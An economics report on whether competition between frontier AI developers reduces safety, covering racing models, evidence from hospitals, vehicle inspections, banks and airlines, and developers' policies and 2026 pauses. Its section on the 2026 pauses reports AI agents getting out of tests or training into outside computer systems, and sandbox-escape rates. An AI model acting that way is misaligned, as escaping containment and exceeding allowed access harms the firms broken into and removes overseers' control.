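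Anthropic has widened access in steps. Most recently, on 30 November, its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) announced that verified government security teams could use Mythos 5.2. OpenAI said it aims to get these tools to trusted defenders before attackers have them. On that reasoning, restrictions should loosen as defenders repair their software. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Help Net Security that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. But by Mozilla's measures, Mythos 5.2 was still about twice as good as Mythos 5.1 at finding them, so each new model may give defenders another set of flaws to fix before wider release is safe.

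## How rivalry between developers changes speed and safety

Competition can lead a developer to cut safety work for fear of being late to market, but under some conditions it gives the developer a reason to wait.

### A race with a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without a disaster. The teams' "enmity", e, measures how much each minds a rival's safe victory. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, as good as its own.

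Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and all choose the same safety level, s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing. But with n teams it would have won anyway one time in n, and then the cut costs it x. The gain and the cost balance when es/μ = 1/n, so

s = μ/(n × e)

up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls as teams join because a team that will probably lose anyway gives up little by taking risks.

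If every team knows all the skill levels, the leader goes just fast enough to stop the second team from overtaking. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.1 in skill can set its safety level no higher than 0.1, because the second team could draw level by dropping its safety to zero. The table gives the average risk when μ and e are both 1.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any skill level | Chance of disaster if everyone knows all of them |
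|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Knowing the skill levels lets a team with a long lead slow down, but short leads are more common, so this information tends to increase risk. *Racing to the precipice* presents this as its surprising result. More teams and greater enmity do the most damage when risk-taking matters more than skill. Raising μ from 1 to 3, which makes skill count for more, lowers the risk with two teams from 50% to zero when skill levels are unknown and from 67% to 30% when they are known.

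The order of these results is more useful than the percentages, which are not forecasts because the model assumes that a winner that did no safety work always causes a disaster. The leading developers' AI systems have performed similarly, which is the most dangerous situation in the model.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival to go first

Choi and colleagues add a second developer to their two-period model of testing and release. Three quantities then decide what happens:

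- The first-mover share, k, is the part of the market that a developer keeps in the second period if it released a safe model first and its rival followed. It lies between one-half and 1.
- The correlation of risks, ρ, is 0 if the two models' dangers are independent and 1 if the models are always both safe or both unsafe.
- The precision of the test, β, is the probability that one period of testing exposes an unsafe model.

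Developers that release together split the profits and the liability equally.

Suppose each model has a 10% chance of being unsafe. A safe model earns its developer 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs its developer 10. Releasing without a test then has an expected value of 0.9 − 1, or −0.1. If the test is perfect, the two developers together earn the most when both wait. But if only one waits, the other gets a share k of the second-period market instead of half whenever both models are safe. This happens 85.5% of the time if ρ, the correlation between the two models' safety, is one-half.

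| First-mover share | Expected gain from going first | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.04 | Both wait |
| 60% | 0.09 | Each releases if it expects the other to |
| 70% | 0.17 | Both release |

At 70%, the gain exceeds the loss of 0.1, so each developer releases at once whatever the other does. Both would have earned more by waiting, and there is a 14.5% chance that they release at least one unsafe model that the test would have caught. At 60%, a developer that releases alone loses more than it gains. But if its rival releases too, they share the first-period loss, and each loses only 0.05, which is less than the gain of 0.09. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out.

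Developers are more likely to race when their models are similar, because similar models tend to be safe or unsafe together. Releasing first increases a developer's market share only if the rival's model is also safe, since a developer gets the whole market if its rival has to withdraw. With a 12% risk for each model and a first-mover share of 70%, both developers wait if the risks are independent, but they may race if the correlation between the risks (ρ) is one-half.

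Correlation can also have the opposite effect when tests are poor. Suppose ρ is 1, so one developer's release reveals whether both models are safe. The test catches only 75% of unsafe models, the risk is 14%, and the first-mover share is again 70%. If both developers wait and test, each expects to earn 0.12. If one releases first, it expects to earn 0.06, while its rival learns from that release whether its own model is safe and expects to earn 0.26. Neither wants to go first, even though their combined profit would rise from 0.25 to 0.32 if one of them did.

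Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only from the developers' point of view. If an unsafe model would cause society a harm of 100, the public is better off when both developers hold back. In the general version of the model, the developers race when the risk is low and wait for each other when it is higher. When the risk is very high, neither would release first even if they could coordinate.

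Liability that would correct a monopolist's choice may not stop a race between developers. In the example with a 10% risk, if a safe model gave customers a gain of 1 and an unsafe one caused harm of 20, a liability of 10 would lead a monopolist to make the right choice. With the same liability, two developers would still release too early if the first mover's share were 70%.

### Why more firms can mean more risk

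*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides fixed resources between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely if it wins. When the same total resources are split among more firms, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

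When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

A simple example with a similar structure shows where the critical number comes from. Suppose a safe winner gains 1, a catastrophe costs every firm 1, and the chance of a catastrophe equals a, the share of resources that the winner put into speed. When somebody finishes, each of n identical firms expects

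(1 − a)/n − a

The first term shrinks as firms join, because each is less likely to win, but every firm bears the whole of the second.

A firm that finishes first expects a payoff of 1 − 2a. Going faster makes its own AI more dangerous, which lowers that payoff by a further 2a at the margin. The firm therefore adds speed until 1 − 4a equals the value of staying in the race. With three firms, this happens at a = 25%, where both are zero. The figures in the table are based on a discount rate of 10% a year and a finishing rate of 10% a year for a firm that puts everything into speed.

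| Firms | Value to each firm when somebody finishes | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 23.9% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | −0.15 | 27.4% | 29.1% |

Extra resources bring the end of the race closer. With two firms, reaching the end is worth something to each on average, so staying in the race becomes more attractive and each can put more into safety. With six, reaching the end is bad for each firm on average, so staying in the race becomes less attractive. Each firm then puts more into speed, because winning is the only compensation. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same reversal at a critical number of firms, though extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner. Nobody knows whether the current number of leading developers, three, is above or below that critical number.

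Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the speed of AI development comes from competition between developers. In his calibration, three competing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If all three followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, this would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4%.

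Gan separates two causes of the faster pace. Developers compete for a prize, and each counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. Removing the competition first closes over 90% of the gap in risk, but the figure depends on which cause is removed first. Averaging the two orders attributes 65% of the gap to the competition, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

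These figures are weaker evidence than their precision suggests. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that developers would choose that speed. Gan therefore treated any haste that discounting and the shared danger couldn't explain as the result of competition for the prize.

The two papers also differ on what one careful firm can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm credibly commits to more safety, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partially, so one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all developers.

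### When the size of the catastrophe makes no difference

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two countries deciding when to deploy AGI. Economists who study investment under uncertainty usually find that a firm facing a large, irreversible loss should wait and learn more. Tan argues that this caution disappears when both sides suffer the loss no matter who causes it.

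Deployment costs I, and safe AGI is worth V. The AGI is safe with probability π, the second country gets a share S of its value, and a catastrophe costs each country D. The leader and the follower expect

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. A country prefers to lead when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π).

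Suppose I is 1, π is 90%, D is 100 and the follower gets nothing. Each country will race to deploy AGI worth more than 1.1. Deployment leaves the leader better off only if AGI is worth more than 12.2, and leaves the two countries together better off only if it is worth more than 23.3. Tan calls the range between 1.1 and 12.2 the "suicide region", because countries deploy there despite expecting a net loss. If D rises to 1,000, the threshold for racing stays at 1.1, while the threshold for the leader to benefit rises to 112.

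Confidence in one's own safety work makes this worse. If a country believes its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance, it sees an extra benefit of 10 in going first. It would then deploy even a worthless AGI, only to stop the rival from going first. The more it fears a catastrophe, the larger this benefit becomes.

Tan's remedy is a liability that only the leader pays. With liability M, the leader's threshold becomes (I + (1 − π)M)/π when the follower gets nothing. This equals the two countries' joint threshold when M is 2D, or 200 in the example. Choi and colleagues' rule for a monopolist sets liability below the full harm because customers share the benefits. In Tan's model, only the two countries benefit or suffer, and 2D is their total harm. The right liability would be higher if the rest of the world were also harmed.

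Tan wants the leader to deposit the money before deployment because nobody could collect it after a global catastrophe. He acknowledges that no country or company could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and suggests smaller sums aimed mainly at survivable disasters. The required sum may be smaller than he calculates, because in his equation the leader pays only if its AGI proves unsafe, while under his proposal the leader would forfeit the deposit for any deployment without independent certification. For example, a certain loss of 20 deters as much as a 10% chance of losing 200.

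### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In Tan's analysis, the size of the catastrophe cancels out of the first country's decision only if the rival would deploy anyway. If the rival would also hold back, waiting avoids the catastrophe, so its size affects the decision.

If the race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the claim that the race has this structure as central to the case made by those who favour racing. It rejects the claim, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, also disputes it.

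Suppose two developers each receive a payoff of 10 for winning safely, −10 for losing to a safe rival, and −40 if there is a catastrophe. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

| What the two sides do | First side's payoff if the risk is 10% | First side's payoff if the risk is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| First races, second holds back | 5 | −5 |
| Both race | −4 | −12 |
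| First holds back, second races | −13 | −19 |

At a risk of 10%, racing is better whether the rival races or holds back, so the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. At 30%, racing is still better against a rival that races, but holding back is better against one that holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Restraint is then stable if each developer expects it from the other.

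With a probability of catastrophe p, a prize W and a loss D, mutual restraint is stable when

pD > (1 − p)W

Here that means a risk above 20%. If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, a risk above 1% would be enough. The harm from losing to a rival isn't part of the condition, but it affects how sure a side must be that its rival will hold back before it should do so itself. At a risk of 30%, a side should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 58% likely to do the same. If the harm from losing were 30 instead of 10, the figure would be 74%.

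Both sides also have to believe that the risk is high. If one puts it at 10% and the other at 30%, the first will race, and the second will race in response.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon similarly found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes the period before a race starts, and that once the race is under way, each side should expect the other to accelerate.

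Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that firms can restrain themselves even during a race. In their model, two firms can change their speed at any time, while knowledge of how to make AI safe advances steadily. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. "Pacing" means moving no faster than safety knowledge.

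Suppose racing raises a firm's own profit by 20% a year, a rival's racing lowers it by 10%, and safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed. Each firm's profit then grows by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both pace. A firm gives up 5 percentage points of growth if both pace, but 10 if it paces while its rival races. The outcomes below assume that the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety.

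| Risk of disaster per year | Stable outcomes when the firms start level with safety knowledge |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects |
| Above 10% | Pacing |

Above 10%, a firm with a lead would slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing. Faster progress in safety knowledge lowers both limits, because firms that keep pace with that knowledge give up less growth. This result is more hopeful than Tan's, although 5% a year is a high risk for a firm to acknowledge it is running.

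Secrecy weakens restraint because a firm that can develop a model privately can build a lead before its rival responds. With a risk of 5.5% a year and a discount rate of 15%, pacing in the example lasts only if the firms discover each other's progress within about a year. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to each other. When firms can respond, seeing a rival's progress makes a promise to slow down credible.

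### How the assumptions change the results

The models that predict the most dangerous races have similar assumptions.

| Model | Reward for being first | Who suffers from a catastrophe | Do customers pay for safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The whole prize | Every team | No |
| Choi and colleagues | Between half and all of the later market | The developer pays its liability and society bears the rest | No, but an unsafe model leaves the market |
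| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A large prize for the winner | Every firm | No |
| Tan | Nearly the whole prize | Both countries equally | No |

Sharing the prize can make a race much safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race between two teams, halving the enmity removes the risk if nobody knows the skill levels and lowers it from 67% to 42% if everyone does. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a similar model to study a promise by developers to share extremely large profits. In Tan's example, the leader would wait for the socially best moment only if the follower got almost 48% of the prize. Gan finds a similar effect if every developer publishes its discoveries immediately, because none can get ahead and all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, publications come late, leave things out and also reach foreign rivals.

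The present market is some way from winner-takes-all, since leads are short and there are several large sellers. That could change if a leader's own models sped up its research enough to keep rivals from catching up. Developers who expect this may race now, even if they are wrong.

The effect of a shared catastrophe depends on what rivals do. If only the country that deployed unsafe AGI suffered, Tan's threshold for going first would rise from 1.1 to 12.2, because a cautious country would escape the harm from its rival's mistake. Many ordinary failures also spare the rival, and may even help it. For example, a developer whose model loses a bank's money may lose the bank's business to a competitor. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, firms can hold back because the disaster would be shared and each knows that the other also wants to avoid it.

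Customer demand for safety reduces the conflict between being safe and winning. Suppose five teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race don't know anyone's skill, and customers' preference for safer models makes up for half of the ground that teams lose by working on safety. Each team then chooses a safety level of 40% instead of 20%. If that preference made up for four-fifths of the lost ground, every team would choose full safety. More competition could then lead to safer products, as long as buyers could tell which ones were safe.

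*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes a similar distinction. It expects fierce competition to produce considerable spending on preventing many types of accident, but finds that research on rare catastrophes is neglected. It also cites reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

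## Evidence on competition and safety from AI companies and other industries

The racing models reach different conclusions because they start from different assumptions, and nobody can test those assumptions by rerunning the AI industry with more or fewer developers. Economists have come closer to such a test in older industries, where the number of rivals varies by place or changed when a government changed the rules. Competition seems to have made English hospitals safer, vehicle inspections more lenient and American banks more willing to take risks.

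### Hospitals that compete for patients

Until 2006, most National Health Service patients in England went to a local hospital under arrangements made by their doctor and a local agency. The government then told doctors to offer patients a choice of at least five hospitals. It also began paying hospitals a fixed amount per patient, depending on the diagnosis, and let them keep any surplus. Hospitals with many others nearby now had to compete for patients, while those in remote towns faced little new competition. In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) compared how the two groups changed.

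Thirty-day survival after heart attacks was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016). The gap in deaths from all causes was similar. Ambulances usually take heart-attack patients to the nearest hospital, so their survival reflects a hospital's overall quality more than which patients chose it. Gaynor and colleagues valued the improvement at about $479 million a year.

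Competing hospitals didn't spend noticeably more than the others. Better management may explain the gain, since a later survey found better management practices in English hospitals that faced more competition. That makes the result less relevant to expensive safeguards, including many in AI.

The fixed payment helps explain why competition worked. Suppose a hospital receives £5,000 for an operation that costs it £4,000. It can't attract patients by charging less, but spending £50,000 on infection control pays off if it brings in more than 50 extra patients. A hospital with rivals nearby can win those patients from them, while a remote hospital has less to gain from the spending because it already treats nearly everyone it could.

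Competition had the opposite effect in the same health service a decade earlier. In the 1990s, health authorities and some doctors bought care for patients and could negotiate the price. Burgess, Gossage and Propper, in *Competition and Quality*, also measured quality by deaths after heart attacks, and found that more competition was associated with worse care. A likely reason is that buyers could easily compare prices but had little information about death rates, so a hospital could win a contract by cutting costs in ways buyers didn't notice.

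### Garages that compete to pass cars

Fixed prices don't help when customers want less safety. New York State required private garages to test cars for faulty emissions controls and set the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Drivers still wanted their cars to pass, even though other people would breathe the exhaust.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages and other sites from 2007 to 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after the researchers adjusted for the car's age, model, mileage and neighbourhood. About 7,000 of every 100,000 cars failed, and one more competitor turned roughly 70 of those failures into passes. Each further competitor had a smaller effect, but the researchers could still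 detect it up to the sixth.

A garage had much more to gain from a loyal customer than from the test fee. Drivers were 11% less likely to come back the next year if their car failed. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year, about half of which was gross profit for the garage. The state audited garages, but in 2010 it revoked or suspended only 175 licences.

Several comparisons count against the explanation that pass rates were higher where there were more garages because cars there were in better condition. Sites that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby garages. Competition also had little effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners rarely switched garages, and more effect for cars whose results were easier to fake. New garages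 responded to competition with the most leniency, perhaps because they had few regular customers and couldn't attract any with a lower price.

Carmakers compete on price, yet rivalry seems to have had a similar effect on them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that used actual emissions data, which are harder to falsify than laboratory tests. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and the number of similar models available to buyers. They found more cheating where competition was fiercer.

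### Banks and airlines with less to lose

A bank's charter value is the value of the future profits it would lose by failing. Suppose a bank with 10 in capital can make a loan that has a 90% chance of earning 5 and a 10% chance of losing 60. The loan loses 1.5 on average. But the bank can lose only its capital and its charter value, because deposit insurance covers loan losses beyond its capital. If its charter value is 50, the bank expects to lose 1.5 and turns the loan down. If competition has reduced its charter value to 20, it expects to gain 1.5 and makes the loan.

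Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, hypothesized that American banks got into trouble in the 1980s, after decades of stability, because growing competition had reduced their charter values. Banks had responded, he argued, by buying riskier assets and holding less capital. He studied 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, using data described in his 1988 working paper, and found that banks took more risk as their charter values fell.

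*Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (Furlong and Kwan, 2005) found that charter value restrained banks' risk-taking less in the later years of its 1986 to 2003 sample, even though charter value had risen substantially. By then, banks held more capital and regulators had tied capital requirements to risk, so banks' caution depended less on their own profits.

In Spain, findings on competition and bank risk-taking depended on how economists measured competition. The working paper *How does competition impact bank risk-taking?* (Jiménez Zambrano, López and Saurina) found no relationship between market concentration and risk. The published version, *How does competition affect bank risk-taking?* (Jimenez, Lopez and Saurina, 2013), tested for a curved relationship and found some support for one. Competition lowers interest rates, so fewer borrowers default, but it also leaves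 the bank with less income to cover the defaults that still happen. The first effect can be larger in a concentrated market and the second in a competitive one. When the economists used the Lerner index instead of concentration, they found that banks with more market power in lending took less risk.

Airlines provide evidence about profit and safety, though not directly about competition. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher in one year was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents in the next, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate is imprecise, and chance could explain it. The relationship was stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so it is unlikely to exist only because well-run airlines were both safer and more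 profitable.

The link was strongest among smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear link among the largest. She suggests that large airlines may have found it easier to raise money, or that federal inspectors may have watched them more closely. Reports of less serious incidents in the 1980s showed the same pattern. At small airlines, a one-point rise in margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer incidents, though airlines may not have reported every incident.

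The United States opened its airline industry to more competition in 1978, and Rose's data show no rise in the risk of accidents afterwards. Lower profits may make an airline less careful, but regulation and better technology can outweigh that effect.

### Why the results point in different directions

| Industry | Who bears the harm | What buyers know or want | Price | Safety under more competition |
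|---|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals after 2006 | Patients | Want good care and can partly recognise it | Fixed | Better |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | Patients | Buyers know prices better than death rates | Negotiated | Worse |
| Vehicle inspection | People who breathe the exhaust | Drivers want a pass | Fixed | Worse |
| American banks, 1970–86 | Deposit insurer, beyond the bank's capital | Insured depositors have little reason to check | Increasingly free | Probably worse |

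Who bears the harm seems to matter most. When prices are fixed, firms compete on whatever customers value, which was survival for hospital patients and leniency for garage customers. When customers want safety, the effect of competition depends on whether they can recognise it and whether a seller can attract them with a lower price instead.

AI developers set their own prices, so the evidence from hospitals in the 1990s may apply to them better than the evidence from after 2006, even where customers care about safety. Customers can compare prices much more easily than they can check for rare failures.

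The garages are the closest parallel for safeguards against misuse. Few customers want help with a crime, but many dislike safeguards that block harmless work, and a developer that loosens them may attract both groups. If new developers behaved like new garages, they would have the most reason to loosen safeguards. Catastrophic risk is closer to the banks' case, since outsiders bear any losses the developer can't pay for. The size of these effects doesn't carry over to AI, because there is no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the millions of failed inspections and hundreds of plane accidents that economists could count.

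### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Anthropic has made the clearest statement by an AI developer that rivalry affects its safety policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. A new version, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and added public plans for safety work and regular risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

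Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead, less careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The racing models follow the same reasoning. The new condition, a promise to pause only when well ahead, also resembles Armstrong and colleagues' result that a leader can provide only as much safety as its lead allows. When leads are short, the promise may rarely apply.

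The policy change is good evidence that competition influenced what Anthropic was willing to promise. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do, because the same argument would appeal to a company that wanted to keep growing and needed a respectable reason to do so. It also doesn't show how much safety changed. Measuring that would require knowing which models Anthropic would have delayed under the old policy and how dangerous they were.

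### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work within months of that change. The main pauses followed incidents in which AI agents got out of tests or training and into outside computer systems.

| Announced | Company | What it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Paused for two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
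| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training tasks | The training tasks stopped for several weeks |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Resumed after OpenAI cut off their internet access |

The August dates come from Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported the September pause. OpenAI also restricted internal work on Astra earlier in August and later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

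These decisions are evidence against the most pessimistic racing models, in which no developer would stop while its rivals were close behind. But the companies gave up fairly little by pausing. Two weeks is short compared with the few months for which the most-used model on OpenRouter usually kept its position, and some of the restrictions at the two companies probably overlapped, so neither was giving up its full lead. Both companies also kept releasing products. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after announcing its pause, and OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run.

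OpenAI took a greater commercial risk in September because it didn't know how long the pause would last. Google announced its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, days later.

Several motives could explain the pauses. A company whose agents break into another firm's computers may have to compensate that firm, and business customers may hesitate to give those agents access to their own systems. An agent that can escape a test might also expose the developer's secrets. Executives may also have worried about the public. Each of these motives would have led to much the same decision.

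The type of harm is a partial clue to whether a company stopped out of self-interest or concern for the public. The break-ins had identifiable victims who could complain or sue, so liability and reputation might have been enough to make a purely selfish company stop. A long pause over a danger with no identifiable victim would be better evidence of concern for the public. OpenAI came closest to this in early August, when it restricted Astra because of what the model might be able to do, but stronger security would also have protected a valuable model from theft.

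The changes since then are easier to measure than the companies' reasons for stopping. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, Mythos 5.2 reached outside the sandbox far less often than Mythos 5. This is a large improvement by a company under strong competitive pressure, though Anthropic ran the tests itself. Customers also want this kind of safety, so the result provides little evidence about safeguards they wouldn't pay for.

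### Testing times and safety ratings

If competition makes developers less careful, the time between training and release should shrink as rivals catch up. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, when it had few close competitors, and released it seven months later. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, whereas it had previously given them several months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

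OpenAI had lost much of its lead in the meantime, so the timing fits the racing models, but it also fits other explanations. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its work more efficient, and a model that builds on one it has already tested may need less checking. METR, which tests frontier models, also said that it had relatively little time to evaluate OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Reports about one company can't show whether developers under more pressure test for less time than others. That comparison would require the dates on which every developer finished training, gave testers access and released each model, and a measure of how dangerous each model was.

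The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers' safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai each received a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D on its plans for preventing an existential catastrophe.

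The leaders therefore did better than the followers, which is consistent with developers taking more care when they have more to lose. But the two groups differ in other ways. Several of the followers release open-weight models, three are Chinese, and the leaders sell more to large businesses that ask about safety. The index also relies heavily on what companies publish or tell the institute, so a developer can raise its grade by disclosing more without making its models safer.

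Rose dealt with a similar problem by comparing each airline with itself in better and worse years. An equivalent AI study would test whether a developer's grade falls when the developer loses its lead and recovers when it regains the lead. With eight companies and only a few editions of the index, there isn't yet enough data to do this.

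## Whether underprovided safety is a distinct market failure

More competition was associated with safer English hospitals but more lenient vehicle inspections, so the number of sellers can't by itself explain why safety falls short. The shortfall is clearly different from monopoly harm, but it is more doubtful whether economists need a new category for it.

### Removing one cause at a time

The safeguard that costs 1 per unit and cuts the harm to outsiders from 4 to 1 can serve as a test. The table shows what happens when sellers pay for none or all of the harm.

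| | Safeguard | Price | Units sold | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller that pays for none of the harm | No | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Competing sellers that pay for none of it | No | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| One seller that pays for all of it | Yes | 7 | 3 | 13.5 |
| Competing sellers that pay for all of it | Yes | 4 | 6 | 18 |

Underprovided safety is a distinct market failure from market power, because fixing either one leaves the other in place. Cutting the price to marginal cost does not improve safety, since competing sellers also skip the safeguard. Making a single seller pay for the harm fixes safety but leaves the markup, with the seller charging 7 per unit when its costs, including the remaining harm, are 4.

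Market power and underprovided safety still interact. Competition that brings the price down to cost lowers welfare by 8 when nobody pays for the harm, but raises it by 4.5 when sellers do. A competition authority that looked only at prices would favour competition in both cases.

The table represents competition as a lower price, but a race to be first can add to the safety shortfall. In Gan's main case, the risk falls from 75% to about 12% without the contest for the prize. That is still higher than the risk of about 6% under a common rule, so some excess risk remains even when nobody gains by arriving first.

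If Gan first makes developers count the whole danger, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap between racing and a common rule. A developer that counts a third of the danger gives every benefit of speed, including beating rivals, three times the weight it should have. Once it counts all of the danger, the contest influences its choices less.

### Three views of the shortfall

Many writers attribute underprovided safety to familiar market failures rather than a distinct one. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who calls catastrophic risks "massive negative externalities". The Takshashila Institution's *AI Safety is a Market Failure*, a blog post from an Indian think tank, describes a problem of hidden information. Anthropic's disclosure that attackers had used Claude helped others defend themselves. But a company that discloses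 misuse risks its reputation and share price, while rivals that keep quiet go unpunished. UChicago Harris calls the race between developers a "classic collective-action problem".

The best argument against treating underprovided safety as a distinct market failure is that existing categories already explain it. Externalities, asymmetric information and public goods are enough to explain why developers would spend too little on safety, and governments have long experience with all three. A new category might lead governments to overlook remedies that work.

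Tan makes the best case that the failure is new. In the usual externality, the person who causes the harm escapes it. A factory owner would burn less coal if she had to live downwind of her chimney. In the race Tan describes, both countries would suffer the full catastrophe and deploy anyway, so making each bear its own loss changes nothing. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where fear of a shared disaster is supposed to hold both sides back.

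The remaining view is that the shortfall is a known combination of market failures at an unusual scale. Gan calls the underlying mechanisms "familiar" and says his contribution is to measure them. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, compares the risks of AI with those of nuclear power in its early years. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also finds that nuclear power is the most direct parallel among the industries it examines.

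Underprovided safety can be seen as a distinct market failure because the problems behind it block one another's remedies. A court can make a company pay for harm, but only up to what the company owns. The government can then require insurance, but insurers normally estimate risk from past accidents, and a record of catastrophes could be built only by letting them happen. Each obstacle is ordinary, but together they leave far fewer workable remedies than any of them would alone.

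Four features might make AI's case new. The table compares them with nuclear power and bank crises, and adds the prize for being first.

| Feature | Nuclear power | Bank crises | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm beyond a firm's assets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Irreversible harm | In part, such as contaminated land | Rarely | Total in the worst cases |
| Disagreement about the probability | Yes | Yes | Yes, with almost no record to settle it |
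| Loss for firms that stay out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large prize for being first | No | Modest | Possibly very large |

### Harm beyond a firm's assets

When the American nuclear industry began in the 1950s, its supporters argued that utilities and reactor suppliers needed a limit on their liability for accidents. Congress set one in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the Act, reactor owners take on all liability for damage to the public up to that limit, and they give up most of their legal defences after a severe release.

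Compensation for a nuclear accident comes in two layers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a possible 5% surcharge. Including the surcharge, the two layers provide about $16.3 billion for one incident. Above that, Congress decides whether to pay and where to find the money.

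If an accident cost $10 billion, owners would thus pay $100 million per reactor, whether the reactor that failed was their own or one a thousand miles away. This gives a careless owner only a weak incentive to improve safety, but it gives the other owners a reason to monitor that owner.

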